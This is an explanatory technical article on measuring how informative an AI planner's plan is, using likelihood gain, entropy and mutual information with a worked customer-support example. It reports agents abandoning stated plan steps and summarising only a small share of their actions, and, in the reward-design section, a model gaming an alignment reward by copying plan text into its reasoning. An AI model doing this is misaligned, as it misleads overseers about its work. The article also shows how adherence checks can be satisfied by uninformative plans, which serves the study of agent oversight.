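# Measuring how informative a plan is by how well it predicts an AI executor's actions

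## Planners, executors and plans that say nothing

Many AI agents split a task between two roles. A planner, usually a large language model, reads the task and writes a plan, typically a short list of steps in ordinary language. An executor, which may be a second model or the same model under a different prompt, receives the task and the plan, then acts by clicking on web pages, editing files or calling other software. Its trajectory consists of its actions and what the environment returns after each one. People who evaluate these systems mostly check whether the agent finished the task and, increasingly, whether the executor followed the plan. Neither check measures how much the plan helps predict the executor's actions. An executor can follow a plan exactly even if the plan rules nothing out or lists only steps the executor would have taken anyway.

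*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), an experiment on web tasks, uses the simplest form of this arrangement. The planner receives the goal and a screenshot of the browser's opening state, and writes one plan. The executor gets that plan and the browser's current state at every step, and has up to 30 actions to finish. Other designs let the plan change during the task. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles and has it revise the remaining steps after each action.

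### Why approve a plan, and why check it afterwards

Plans appeal to a supervisor because they are short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, while the median plan had six steps. The agent's final summary is a poor substitute for the log, since on average it referred to only about one action in eleven. So a supervisor might reasonably read and approve a six-step plan before the agent acts, and later check only that the actions matched it.

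The check matters because agents don't always follow their stated plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich were able to recover both a stated plan and a log from 2,646 of those sessions. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose, and the researchers added steps from the agents' task lists. They then sorted the planned steps and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. A stricter score also takes order into account. It is the share of planned steps left out of the longest series that appears in the log in the planned order. If the plan is to read, write and run, and the log shows only a read followed by a run, the score is one third. The average score was 0.357.

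These figures may understate or overstate how often agents depart from their plans. With only six types, a plan to edit one file counts as fulfilled once the agent edits any file, which hides some departures. But in a hand check, 33 of 171 extracted steps did not appear in the agent's text, so some of the "abandoned" steps were never part of its plan. The odds that a developer later changed the agent's code were the same however far the agent had strayed from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The researchers connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that people use plans as a resource while acting, and that plans do not control the action.

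Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran a more controlled study. A model first declared one of four planning modes: a fixed list, a step-by-step plan open to revision, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a search over several competing plans. It then wrote a plan of that kind and passed it to a general-purpose executor, which picked one action at a time. The executor had the plan in its input, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. For comparison, the researchers also ran this executor with no plan, and ran special executors whose code enforced the declared mode. They tested three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs).

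A rule-based program checked whether runs with the general-purpose executor kept to their plans. A run passed only if every checkable step occurred in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs passed on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and 42% to 68% passed on WebArena. Longer plans passed much less often. On ALFWorld, the pass rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and close to zero for longer plans. Some of this decline occurs because one failed step fails the whole run. If each step independently had a five-in-six chance of being carried out in order, 40% of five-step plans and 28% of seven-step plans would pass, but the observed decline is steeper than that.

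The measurement has a weakness, though, because careful readers apparently disagree about whether a given run kept its plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34.

### Scoring adherence

Plan adherence is the degree to which the executor's actions match the plan. The usual way to score it is to show the whole trajectory to another language model and ask for a grade. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a well-specified version, the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which assigns a separate judge to each of several qualities, including plan adherence and plan quality. The adherence judge copies out the plan, lists each deviation and then gives a score from 0 to 3. A 3 requires that the agent completed every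 step or explicitly justified any deviation by citing an outside obstacle. A 0 means the agent skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without explanation.

This judge is useful for detecting departures from a plan, though it flags them a little too readily. On 59 held-out trajectories from a research agent, it caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had marked. Only 52% of its flags matched a marked error, although the researchers found that some of the other flags were real errors that the annotators had missed. When scores were grouped into three bands, the judge and human scores agreed on 86% of trajectories.

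Jia and colleagues define adherence as independent of plan quality, and they instruct the quality judge to ignore everything the agent did. That judge's top grade requires sufficient detail, so a vague plan should lose marks there. But a detailed, sensible plan that lists exactly what the agent would have done anyway could get full marks for both adherence and quality, because neither judge has any evidence of how the agent behaves without the plan.

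Replacing the judge with a formula leaves the same gap. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories of a coding agent whose standard plan has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. They multiply three fractions and take the cube root:

- the share of planned phases that occurred;
- the share that first occurred in the right relative order;
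- the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned.

An agent that navigates, patches and submits scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall. But when Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small, one of their four models, still went through the standard phases in order in most of its runs. Much of its high compliance therefore didn't come from following the plan. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, complied least with the standard plan but solved far fewer problems without it.

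### A support agent with two records

A small example with invented figures shows the gap, and later sections use it for their calculations. A customer-support agent receives a ticket, and its first action is to open record A, open record B or do something else.

| What the executor receives | Opens A | Opens B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Task and "A first" plan | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
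| Task and "B first" plan | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Task and generic plan | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The top row shows the executor's default behaviour, the probabilities of its actions when it gets the task without a plan. "A first" is a restating plan, which names the course the executor would most likely have taken without it. A generic plan, such as "look up the relevant record, then resolve the customer's problem", would fit almost any task of the same kind. Here it leaves the default probabilities unchanged.

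An arbitrary plan is harder to spot. It picks one of the executor's usual courses of action at random, as often as the executor would choose it without a plan. For example, a planner might ignore the ticket and randomly write "A first" 85% of the time, "B first" 10% of the time and some other opening 5% of the time. Each plan is definite, and an executor that follows plans will carry it out. But over many tickets, the mix of first actions is the same as it would be with no planner, and no ticket has a better chance of getting the record it needs.

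Suppose developers reward the planner when the executor follows its plan. In PilotRL (Lu et al.), a judge model gives the executor 2 points for an action that fully complies with the current plan step, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. In the example, with no partial credit, "A first" averages 1.82 points and "B first" averages 1.96. The generic plan averages 1.90, because opening either record counts as looking up a record. If the executor's actions don't depend on the plan, "A first" still averages 1.70 and the generic plan 1.90, but "B first" drops to 0.20. The planner's safe choices are therefore "A first" and the generic plan, which contribute almost nothing.

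Real training schemes contain a weaker form of this incentive. After teaching the executor to comply, Lu and colleagues train the planner with a reward that includes an "executability" grade, which depends partly on how closely the executor's actions match the plan. The reward also includes terms for the plan's correctness and for completing the task, which penalise plans that don't work. But if the executor already solves a task by default, a plan that just restates what it would do anyway can earn the full reward. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) similarly trains the executor to follow plans, then freezes it while the planner learns. A compliant executor makes "B first" less risky for the planner, but rewarding adherence still does little to favour it.

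In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that splits a question into sub-questions before it searches for documents. Its alignment reward measured word overlap between each sub-question and the reasoning the model wrote at that step. Around training step 90, the model was copying the plan's text word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed. Giving the full reward for any overlap above 0.25 removed the benefit of further copying and kept training stable. The reward had some value, since dropping it altogether lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by about two percentage points. But the model gamed the reward through its reasoning, not its plan, so this is evidence that models exploit alignment scores in general, and only indirect evidence about restating plans.

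Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, come closer. Their model writes an analysis of a mathematics problem, a "preplan", before its plan, and earns a reward when the two agree. They warn that the model can earn this reward trivially by putting the derivation into the preplan, and they add a penalty to stop that. They argue this point but don't measure it separately. When they replaced the preplan with a content-free placeholder, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.2% to 94.2% for one model and from 84.8% to 80.2% for another, so a score based on results alone would barely separate the empty preplans from the real ones.

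### Four quantities

The measures in later sections compare the executor's behaviour with and without the plan, or under different plans. They use four quantities from information theory, given here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The **log-probability** of an action is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 if the action is certain and becomes more negative as the action becomes less likely. Without a plan, opening record B has a log-probability of ln 0.10 = −2.30. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive actions multiply, so their log-probabilities add up over a trajectory. The likelihood gain is the log-probability of the actions with the plan minus their log-probability without it.

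**Entropy** measures how uncertain an action is before it happens. It is the average of the log-probabilities, each weighted by its probability, with the sign reversed:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

The default behaviour has an entropy of 0.52 nats. Three equally likely actions would have 1.10.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With $p$ for the probabilities under the plan and $q$ for the default:

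$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence from the default is 2.18 nats for "B first", 0.018 nats for "A first", and exactly 0 for the generic plan.

**Mutual information** is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the planner writes "A first" for half the tickets and "B first" for the other half. For someone who has not seen the plan, the first-action probabilities are the average of those two rows (0.46, 0.515 and 0.025), which has an entropy of 0.79 nats. For someone who has seen it, the average entropy is 0.24 nats. The mutual information between plan and first action is the difference, 0.55 nats. The baseline here is the average over the planner's own plans, not the executor's default behaviour, so an arbitrary plan can score well.

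### Predicting, causing, improving

Three questions about a plan are easily confused: whether it predicts the executor's actions, whether it causes them, and whether it improves the result.

A plan predicts an executor's actions if someone who reads it can forecast them better than from the task alone. A plan can do this even when it has no effect on the executor. For example, if the planner and the executor each infer from a ticket that they should look at record B, the plan will mention B and the executor will open B, but the executor would have opened B without the plan. The plan would still be informative to an observer who had not made that inference.

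To test whether a plan caused the executor's actions, a researcher has to remove or replace the plan and run the executor again, because causation depends on what the executor would have done with a different plan or none. The table above shows the result of such an intervention: adding "B first" to the input raises the probability of opening B from 0.10 to 0.98. A log of completed runs doesn't contain that comparison, even if the actions closely match the plans.

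Whether a plan helps depends on which record the ticket needs. If the answer is in record A, "B first" changes the executor's actions greatly and makes it fail in nearly every case. Real plans can also fail to help. Oota and colleagues found that adding a plan to the input raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 44% to 48% on ALFWorld but lowered it from 5.8% to 3.8% on Mind2Web. A judge's ratings of the plans were only weakly correlated with success on individual ALFWorld tasks, never above 0.18 in absolute value. A plan that carries very little information can still help. When the answer is in record A, "A first" diverges from the default by only 0.018 nats, yet it sends six more tickets in every hundred to the right place.

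## How much a plan raises the probability of the actions taken

Likelihood gain compares how probable the executor's actions were with and without the plan, on a logarithmic scale. A gain of zero means the actions were just as probable without the plan. A gain of 2.3 nats means the plan made them about ten times as probable.

### Why the environment drops out

At each step $t$ the executor picks an action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far. The environment then returns an observation $o_t$. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is therefore a product over its steps:

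$$P(\tau\mid\text{plan})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t,\text{plan})\;E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the executor's probability for an action and $E$ is the environment's probability for an observation. Deleting the plan changes $\pi$. It leaves $E$ alone, because a website or a database responds to the action and has no access to the plan. So when we divide the probability with the plan by the probability without it, every $E$ cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves a sum over the executor's steps:

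$$G(\tau)=\ln\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{plan})}{P(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln\pi(a_t\mid h_t,\text{plan})-\ln\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Nobody could compute the measure in practice without this cancellation, because $E$ is unknown for a live website. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same step to compare two versions of a model on one recorded run. According to *InterQ-RL* (2026), both versions must face the same tasks, environment and rules of interaction, and the comparison must use the same recorded history. Observations still matter because they are part of the history behind later actions, but they receive no probability themselves, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes for its own model of an agent.

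The cancellation can fail if another language model plays a simulated customer in the environment. If that model can read the plan, its replies depend on the plan and $E$ stays in the formula. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026), a study of how plans steer customer-service and office agents, avoided this by hiding the plans from its simulated customers.

The sum should also leave out the planner's probability of writing the plan. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the probability of a trajectory with a plan, which gives the joint probability of plan and trajectory. Comparing that with the no-plan probability would penalise a plan for its length. If each token (a word or piece of a word) had a log-probability of −1 nat, a 100-token plan would lower the score by 100 nats.

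### Computing the gain

With access to the executor's probabilities, the procedure is short:

1. Run the executor with the plan and record every action and observation.
2. Feed the transcript back through the executor with the plan in place, and read off the probability of each token in each recorded action.
3. Delete the plan, leave every other character as it was, and read off the probabilities of the same tokens.
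4. Subtract the log-probabilities, add up the differences, and divide by the number of tokens or actions if the comparison calls for it.

In steps 2 and 3, the model scores the existing transcript without generating anything, a technique known as teacher forcing. The scoring therefore adds no sampling noise, and the environment doesn't have to run again. One pass over a transcript gives the probability of every token in it, so an executor that doesn't reason before acting needs only two passes if the whole transcript fits in its input.

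The closest published procedure measures how a user's reply, rather than a plan, affects the probability of an agent's next action. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that have to ask users for missing details. It scores the agent's recorded next action twice, once with the reply in the transcript and once with the reply replaced by "No information found.", and averages the difference over the action's tokens. The same calculation with a plan in place of the reply gives likelihood gain per token. InfoPO repeats the comparison for every reply in a conversation, but total running time typically stayed well below double because scoring fixed text in batches is much faster than generating it.

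### The support agent's gains

In the support example, the plan "A first" raises the probability of opening A from 0.85 to 0.91, a gain of ln(0.91/0.85) = 0.07 nats. The plan "B first" raises the probability of opening B from 0.10 to 0.98, a gain of ln(0.98/0.10) = 2.28 nats. The generic plan's gain is 0 nats whatever the executor does.

A single run can mislead. One time in a hundred, the executor opens A despite the "B first" plan, and that run scores ln(0.01/0.85) = −4.44. It is better to average over the actions the executor might take with the plan:

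- "A first": 0.91 × 0.07 + 0.05 × (−0.69) + 0.04 × (−0.22) = 0.02 nats
- "B first": 0.01 × (−4.44) + 0.98 × 2.28 + 0.01 × (−1.61) = 2.18 nats

This expected gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default. It can't be negative, though the gain from one run can.

Real agents can produce almost the same pattern. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 96 retail support tasks, each with two records worth reading. The model read record A first in 84.90% of runs without a plan and in 90.89% with a plan that put A first. It read record B first in 2.60% of runs without a plan and in 94.01% with a plan that put B first. Those rates imply gains of 0.07 nats for A and 3.59 for B. These gains are rough because the rates pool many tasks, and the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

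The gain for A is small mainly because the executor was already likely to choose A, not because it disobeys the plan. The gain on an action cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the action's default probability, so in the support example even a plan that made record A certain would gain only 0.16 nats. The formula does not depend on whether the action was right. Even when the ticket's answer is in record A, "A first" gains only 0.02 nats on average, while "B first" gains 2.18.

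This gets worse as executors improve. If an executor already opens the right record 99% of the time, a planner can gain at most 0.01 nats by naming that record.

A reader who knows the executor's habits learns little from a plan that agrees with the executor's default. A supervisor who thought A and B equally likely, at 0.475 each, would learn more from "A first", gaining ln(0.91/0.475) = 0.65 nats when the executor opens A. Likelihood gain uses the executor's default as its baseline, which may be quite different from the supervisor's expectations.

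Arbitrary plans score well on this measure, even when their openings are chosen at random in the executor's usual proportions. If the executor always follows them, the average gain is 0.85 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 2.30 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.52 nats, nearly thirty times the gain from "A first".

Whether the executor had the plan when it acted also matters. *AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes the same log ratio for a "skill" text, which lists useful subgoals and patterns of action and so resembles a plan. It adds the text only for scoring, after the agent has acted without it, and uses the result to compare turns within a run during training. This method would work badly for scoring plans, because actions drawn from the default are, on average, at least as probable under the default as under any plan. The generic plan would still score 0, and "B first" would score −3.63.

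### What to put in the plan's place

Deleting the plan removes its advice, but it also shortens the input, removes any general instructions the plan contained, and may remove a heading. An executor that always received a plan in training may behave oddly without one, which would make even a generic plan appear to help. Replacing the plan with neutral text of equal length is meant to control for some of these effects.

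The evidence on whether the neutral text matters is mixed. Kong and colleagues replaced the missing reply with their usual sentence, the sentence "Empty observation.", random tokens, or a repeated padding token. The average scores were 0.207, 0.193, 0.220 and 0.205 respectively, and none of the alternatives differed significantly from the usual sentence. Li and colleagues kept a plan's general guidance and replaced only the sentence that set the priority with a reminder that favoured neither record. Compared with no plan, the edited plan changed how often the executor chose A by between −6.7 and +26.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The largest shift, for GPT-5.4 Mini on airline tasks, had a 95% interval of 8.3 to 46.7 points, the only one of the six reported intervals that excluded zero.

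These results are compatible because the substitutes in *InfoPO* had no content, whereas the guidance in *The Default Trap* could include advice on preparation and company policy. A text can be neutral between A and B and still change what the executor does. If such a text raised the default probability of A from 0.85 to 0.90 in the support example, the gain from opening A under "A first" would fall from 0.07 to 0.01 nats.

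Using another task's plan as the baseline tests whether the plan fits this task in particular, but a poor choice of baseline can make the score very misleading. Suppose the borrowed plan is "B first", which makes the baseline probability of opening A only 0.01. "A first" then gains ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.51 nats, and a restating plan looks more informative than anything else in the example. Averaging over many alternative plans makes the score depend less on any one of them, and leads to mutual information.

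The baseline should also account for copying, because quoting an exact command in a plan probably makes that command more likely even without the advice. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that leaving a failed tool call and its error message in an agent's transcript made six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to make the same call again. Gumaan then scored the call after an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure, and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Larger models within a family copied less, so the figure may not apply to today's leading models. A researcher could separate copying from the effect of the advice by using a baseline text that mentions the command without recommending it.

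The rest of the input has to stay fixed whichever text replaces the plan, because even the order of the records can change the default.

### Totals and averages

Longer actions accumulate more nats. In Gumaan's experiments, the failure record raised the log-probability of repeating a tool call by 17.38 nats on average, and of repeating a faulty program by 73.55. The programs were about five times as long as the tool calls, and both effects came to roughly one nat per token. The advantage of the total over the per-token average is that it doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens.

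Averaging over tokens can hide a decisive choice. If a tool call takes 20 tokens and only the record's name depends on the plan, the 2.28 nats from "B first" average 0.11 per token, and they would average 0.06 if the call took 40 tokens. Averaging over actions removes the effect of call length, but a plan that settles only this one choice in a 30-action trajectory still scores 0.08 nats per action, however much depended on the choice.

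In a total, by contrast, many slight changes add up. A plan that raises the probability of each of 30 actions from 0.80 to 0.90 gains only 0.12 nats per action but 3.5 in total, more than "B first". *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses both scales to compare a trained agent with the model it was trained from. The trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the original model, so the study also adds up a log ratio over the whole trajectory. For plans, it is probably most useful to report both the gain at each step and the total.

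The step figures are easy to misread because each one holds the history fixed. Once the executor has opened record B, it may continue from what it finds there exactly as it would have without a plan. All the gain then falls on the first action, opening record B, even though the later actions followed from it.

An action can also remain improbable after a large total increase in its log-probability. In one of the models that Gumaan tested, Qwen3-0.6B, the failed call's log-probability rose by 21.5 nats, but the model still never reproduced the call when it generated the most probable token at each position. Gumaan had fixed those calls in advance. Scoring a reference trajectory that the executor never produced carries the same risk, so the procedure above starts by running the executor with the plan.

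### Executors that reason before they act

Many executors write out some reasoning before each action, and the reasoning varies from run to run. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, a method for speeding up research agents, write the probability of an action as a sum over possible reasoning traces $z$:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h,z)$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, so a researcher has to sample reasoning traces, calculate the action's probability after each one, and average the results. Likelihood gain requires two of these averages, one over traces written with the plan and one over traces written without it.

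Deleting only the plan and keeping the recorded reasoning in the transcript can make the measured gain far too small, because the reasoning may well repeat the plan's content. If it contains "the plan puts B first, so I'll open B", the executor would still open B with a probability of perhaps 0.97 after the deletion, and the gain would shrink from 2.28 nats to 0.01. Earlier reasoning causes the same problem if it stays in the history.

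Scoring the reasoning tokens together with the action tokens avoids the sampling. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* does this in its trajectory ratio to compare two models' complete responses. For plans, this score would mix the plan's effect on the reasoning with its effect on the actions, so an executor that repeats the plan in its reasoning and then acts as it would have without the plan would show a large gain.

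Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities across traces, instead of the probabilities themselves, overstates the gain. Suppose that without a plan nine traces in ten lead towards A, after which the executor opens B with probability 0.01, and the tenth leads towards B, after which it opens B with probability 0.91. The average probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, which gives the correct gain of 2.28 nats. Averaging the logarithms would give 4.13 nats. Small samples also tend to overstate the gain. With ten sampled traces, there is a 35% chance that none leads towards B, and the estimated gain is then 4.58 nats.

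### When the service hides its probabilities

Commercial services often don't reveal token probabilities, but the researcher can instead run the executor many times with and without the plan and count what it does, as Li and colleagues did. Counting works for a choice between two records but not for exact text, because two runs rarely produce the same search query word for word, and Zhong and colleagues point out that differently worded queries can mean the same thing. So the researcher first has to group the actions, for example into "opens A", "opens B" and "something else". With grouping, dictating the wording of a query that the executor would have made in other words no longer adds nats to a plan's score.

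The main difficulty is estimating the gain for actions that are rare without a plan. If the true default probability of opening B is 0.10, then 50 runs estimate its logarithm with a standard error of about 0.42 nats, and it takes about 1,000 runs to bring this below 0.10. If an action never occurs in the default runs, the estimated gain is infinite. This happened with GPT-5.6 Luna on Li and colleagues' airline tasks, where the model read record B first in none of the 56 runs without a plan and in all 112 runs with the B plan. A common fix is to add a small imaginary count to each outcome. If the outcomes are "B" and "not B", adding half a count to each gives a gain of 4.7 nats, and adding a whole count gives 4.1. The data don't determine which is better. Li and colleagues instead report differences in probability, which stay finite.

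Sampling every step also takes a lot of compute. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's logs has 59 actions, so drawing 50 samples per step without the plan would require 2,950 extra generations.

The alternative is to score the actions with a substitute model whose probabilities are available. This takes little compute, but the substitute has its own default behaviour. If it would open record B with probability 0.40 without a plan and, like the executor, with probability 0.98 when given the plan "B first", the gain falls from 2.28 nats to 0.90. The result then measures how informative the plan is to the substitute, which is useful if the substitute stands for a supervisor or a monitor. It is much weaker evidence of whether the plan changed what the executor did.

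### Gain and entropy reduction

A simpler measure is how much a text narrows the executor's choice, calculated as the entropy of its default behaviour minus the entropy with the text. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning on entropy in 134 ALFWorld tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average entropy of the next action was 1.23 when the agent acted immediately and 0.30 when it wrote a short thought before every action. If the entropies use natural logarithms, that is like going from about 3.4 equally likely actions to about 1.3.

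A thought can narrow an agent's choice of actions without improving it. In a task to heat an apple and put it in the bin, Kim and colleagues inserted different thoughts at the same point. A relevant thought concentrated the probabilities on suitable actions, while two thoughts with wrong or conflicting content moved probability to unsuitable ones. Across the 134 tasks, the thoughts raised this model's success rate only from 21.6% to 29.1%, despite the large fall in entropy.

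Likelihood gain rewards confident error too, but it ranks plans differently. The support example shows how, with two hypothetical plans added:

| Plan | Entropy reduction (nats) | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "A first" | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| "A first", always obeyed | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| "B first" | 0.41 | 2.18 |
| Confusing plan, after which all three openings are equally likely | −0.58 | 0.72 |

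Under entropy reduction, a plan that restates what the executor would probably do anyway scores higher than "B first" if the executor always obeys it, because it removes all the remaining uncertainty. Likelihood gain correctly gives the restating plan a low score, because the plan barely changes the executor's default behavior. But likelihood gain rewards any change from the default, including a change for the worse. It therefore gives a good score to the confusing plan, which only makes the executor erratic, and garbled instructions could outscore a correct plan. Reporting the entropy next to the gain would show when this happens.

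Both measures also depend on the kind of action. Zhong and colleagues studied research agents that mostly do two things: search, which means writing a query, and visit, which means choosing a page from the results and saying what to extract from it. They scored actions by average log-probability per token, with and without reasoning beforehand. Without reasoning, searches were less probable than visits. Reasoning raised the log-probability of both, but considerably more for searches. Their explanation is that a search can take many reasonable forms, while the results on the page already limit the options for a visit. Copying may also contribute, if the reasoning tends to end with a draft of the query.

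In this case the probabilities agreed with the agents' results. When Zhong and colleagues removed the reasoning before searches, accuracy on the GAIA benchmark of research questions fell from 63.1% to 57.3% for one model and from 29.1% to 23.3% for another, a drop of six questions out of 103 for each. When they removed it before visits, the first model answered one more question correctly and the second answered one fewer.

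A plan for a search-heavy task can therefore score higher than an equally good plan for a task that consists mostly of picking from lists. Comparing plans across tasks is fair only if the researcher compares actions of the same kind.

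## Mutual information between tasks, plans and actions

Likelihood gain compares a plan with no plan. A researcher can also compare the plan with others the planner might have written for the same task. The mutual information between plan and actions, given the task, measures how much the executor's actions depend on which of these plans it receives. It is low if the executor would act in much the same way under any of them. The mutual information between task and plan doesn't involve the executor, and it can be used to detect generic plans, because it is low when the planner writes similar plans for different tasks.

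### How much the actions depend on the plan

Let $\rho(p\mid x)$ be the probability that the planner writes plan $p$ for task $x$, and $\pi(a\mid x,p)$ the probability that the executor then takes actions $a$. Someone who knows the task but can't see the plan faces the average over plans:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_p \rho(p\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,p)$$

The mutual information is the average log-ratio between the two, where the average runs over tasks, the plans written for them and the actions that follow:

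$$I(\text{plan};\text{actions}\mid\text{task})=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x,p)}{\bar\pi(a\mid x)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the plan and the actions, given the task, is zero if the executor ignores the plan. It can't exceed the entropy of the plan given the task, because a plan can't convey more information than there was uncertainty about it. The actions can be a single choice or a whole trajectory. For a trajectory, the environment's probabilities cancel as before if the environment can't see the plan, but the average over plans has to be taken on the probability of the whole trajectory, not separately at each step.

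The condition "given the task" is easy to forget, but without it a plan can appear to influence an executor that never reads it. Suppose half the tickets concern record A and half concern record B. The planner always names the relevant record, and the executor ignores the plan but opens the relevant record 95% of the time. The plan and action then have 0.49 nats of mutual information across all tickets, because both depend on the ticket, but none for any single ticket. Likewise, the 0.55 nats calculated earlier for a planner that writes "A first" and "B first" equally often is evidence of influence only if the planner would write either plan for the same ticket.

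### Splitting the likelihood gain in two

Expected likelihood gain is this mutual information plus one other term. To see this, multiply and divide by the plan-averaged probability inside the logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x,p)}{\pi(a\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x,p)}{\bar\pi(a\mid x)}+\ln\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}$$

Now average both sides over tasks, plans and actions. The left side becomes the expected gain. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information, by definition. The second doesn't mention the plan, so its average depends only on how often each action occurs overall, which is $\bar\pi$. That makes it the Kullback-Leibler divergence of plan-averaged behaviour from the default:

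$$\mathbb{E}[G]=I(\text{plan};\text{actions}\mid\text{task})+\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose that, on a given ticket, a planner writes "A first" 90% of the time and "B first" 10% of the time. Averaged over these plans, the executor's probabilities are 0.820 for A, 0.143 for B and 0.037 for something else.

- The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 2.176 = 0.234 nats.
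- "A first" diverges from the average behaviour by 0.045 nats and "B first" by 1.829, so the mutual information is 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 1.829 = 0.224 nats.
- The average behaviour diverges from the default by 0.011 nats.

The parts add up to 0.234 before rounding. Other planners divide their gain very differently:

| Planner, on a given ticket | Expected gain | Mutual information | Change in average behaviour |
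|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A first" | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Always "B first" | 2.18 | 0 | 2.18 |
| "A first" 90%, "B first" 10% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| "A first" or "B first" by coin toss | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Arbitrary plans, always obeyed | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

The algebra holds for any baseline, including a neutral text or a plan borrowed from another task. So the mutual information is the lowest expected gain that any baseline can produce, and researchers who use it don't have to choose a baseline. The drawback is that a plan's score then depends on what else the planner might have written.

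The second row shows how serious that drawback can be. A single fixed plan has zero mutual information with the actions, even if it reverses what the executor does. A planner that always writes the best plan for each ticket also scores zero, because the ticket already determines the plan, so reading the plan resolves no uncertainty. The same is true of a language model that always picks its most probable next token. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, could raise the score without making any plan better.

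### Why arbitrary plans score so well

If the executor always obeys an arbitrary plan, the plan fully determines the action, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the average behaviour. The plans follow the default rates, so the average behaviour matches the default. The second term is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the 0.52 nats already found for likelihood gain. A planner that chooses at random thus gets the highest score possible on either measure without changing average behaviour, because a plan can't provide more information about the actions than their entropy.

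The second term is more useful here than the mutual information. If success depends only on the task and the trajectory, then matching the default's average behaviour on every task also means matching its success rate. If average behaviour diverges from the default by $D$ nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the success rate can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For the 90/10 planner, this limit is about seven percentage points in either direction.

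A large second term proves little, though. The coin-tossing planner in the table changes average behaviour by 0.54 nats but uses the ticket no more than the arbitrary planner does.

### Estimating it from sibling plans

Calculating the plan-averaged behaviour exactly would require every plan the planner might write. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) approximate the corresponding average for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They sample 16 responses to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning. They then score each answer under the reasoning that produced it, and again as an average over all 16 pieces of reasoning. They mainly use the score as a training reward, but it works equally well as a measurement.

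For plans, the planner would write $K$ plans for one task and the executor would run once with each. The score for run $i$ is

$$\hat I_i=\ln\pi(a_i\mid x,p_i)-\ln\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(a_i\mid x,p_k)$$

With 16 plans per task, this means scoring each of the 16 sets of actions under all 16 plans, or 256 combinations. The scoring doesn't require the executor to generate anything new.

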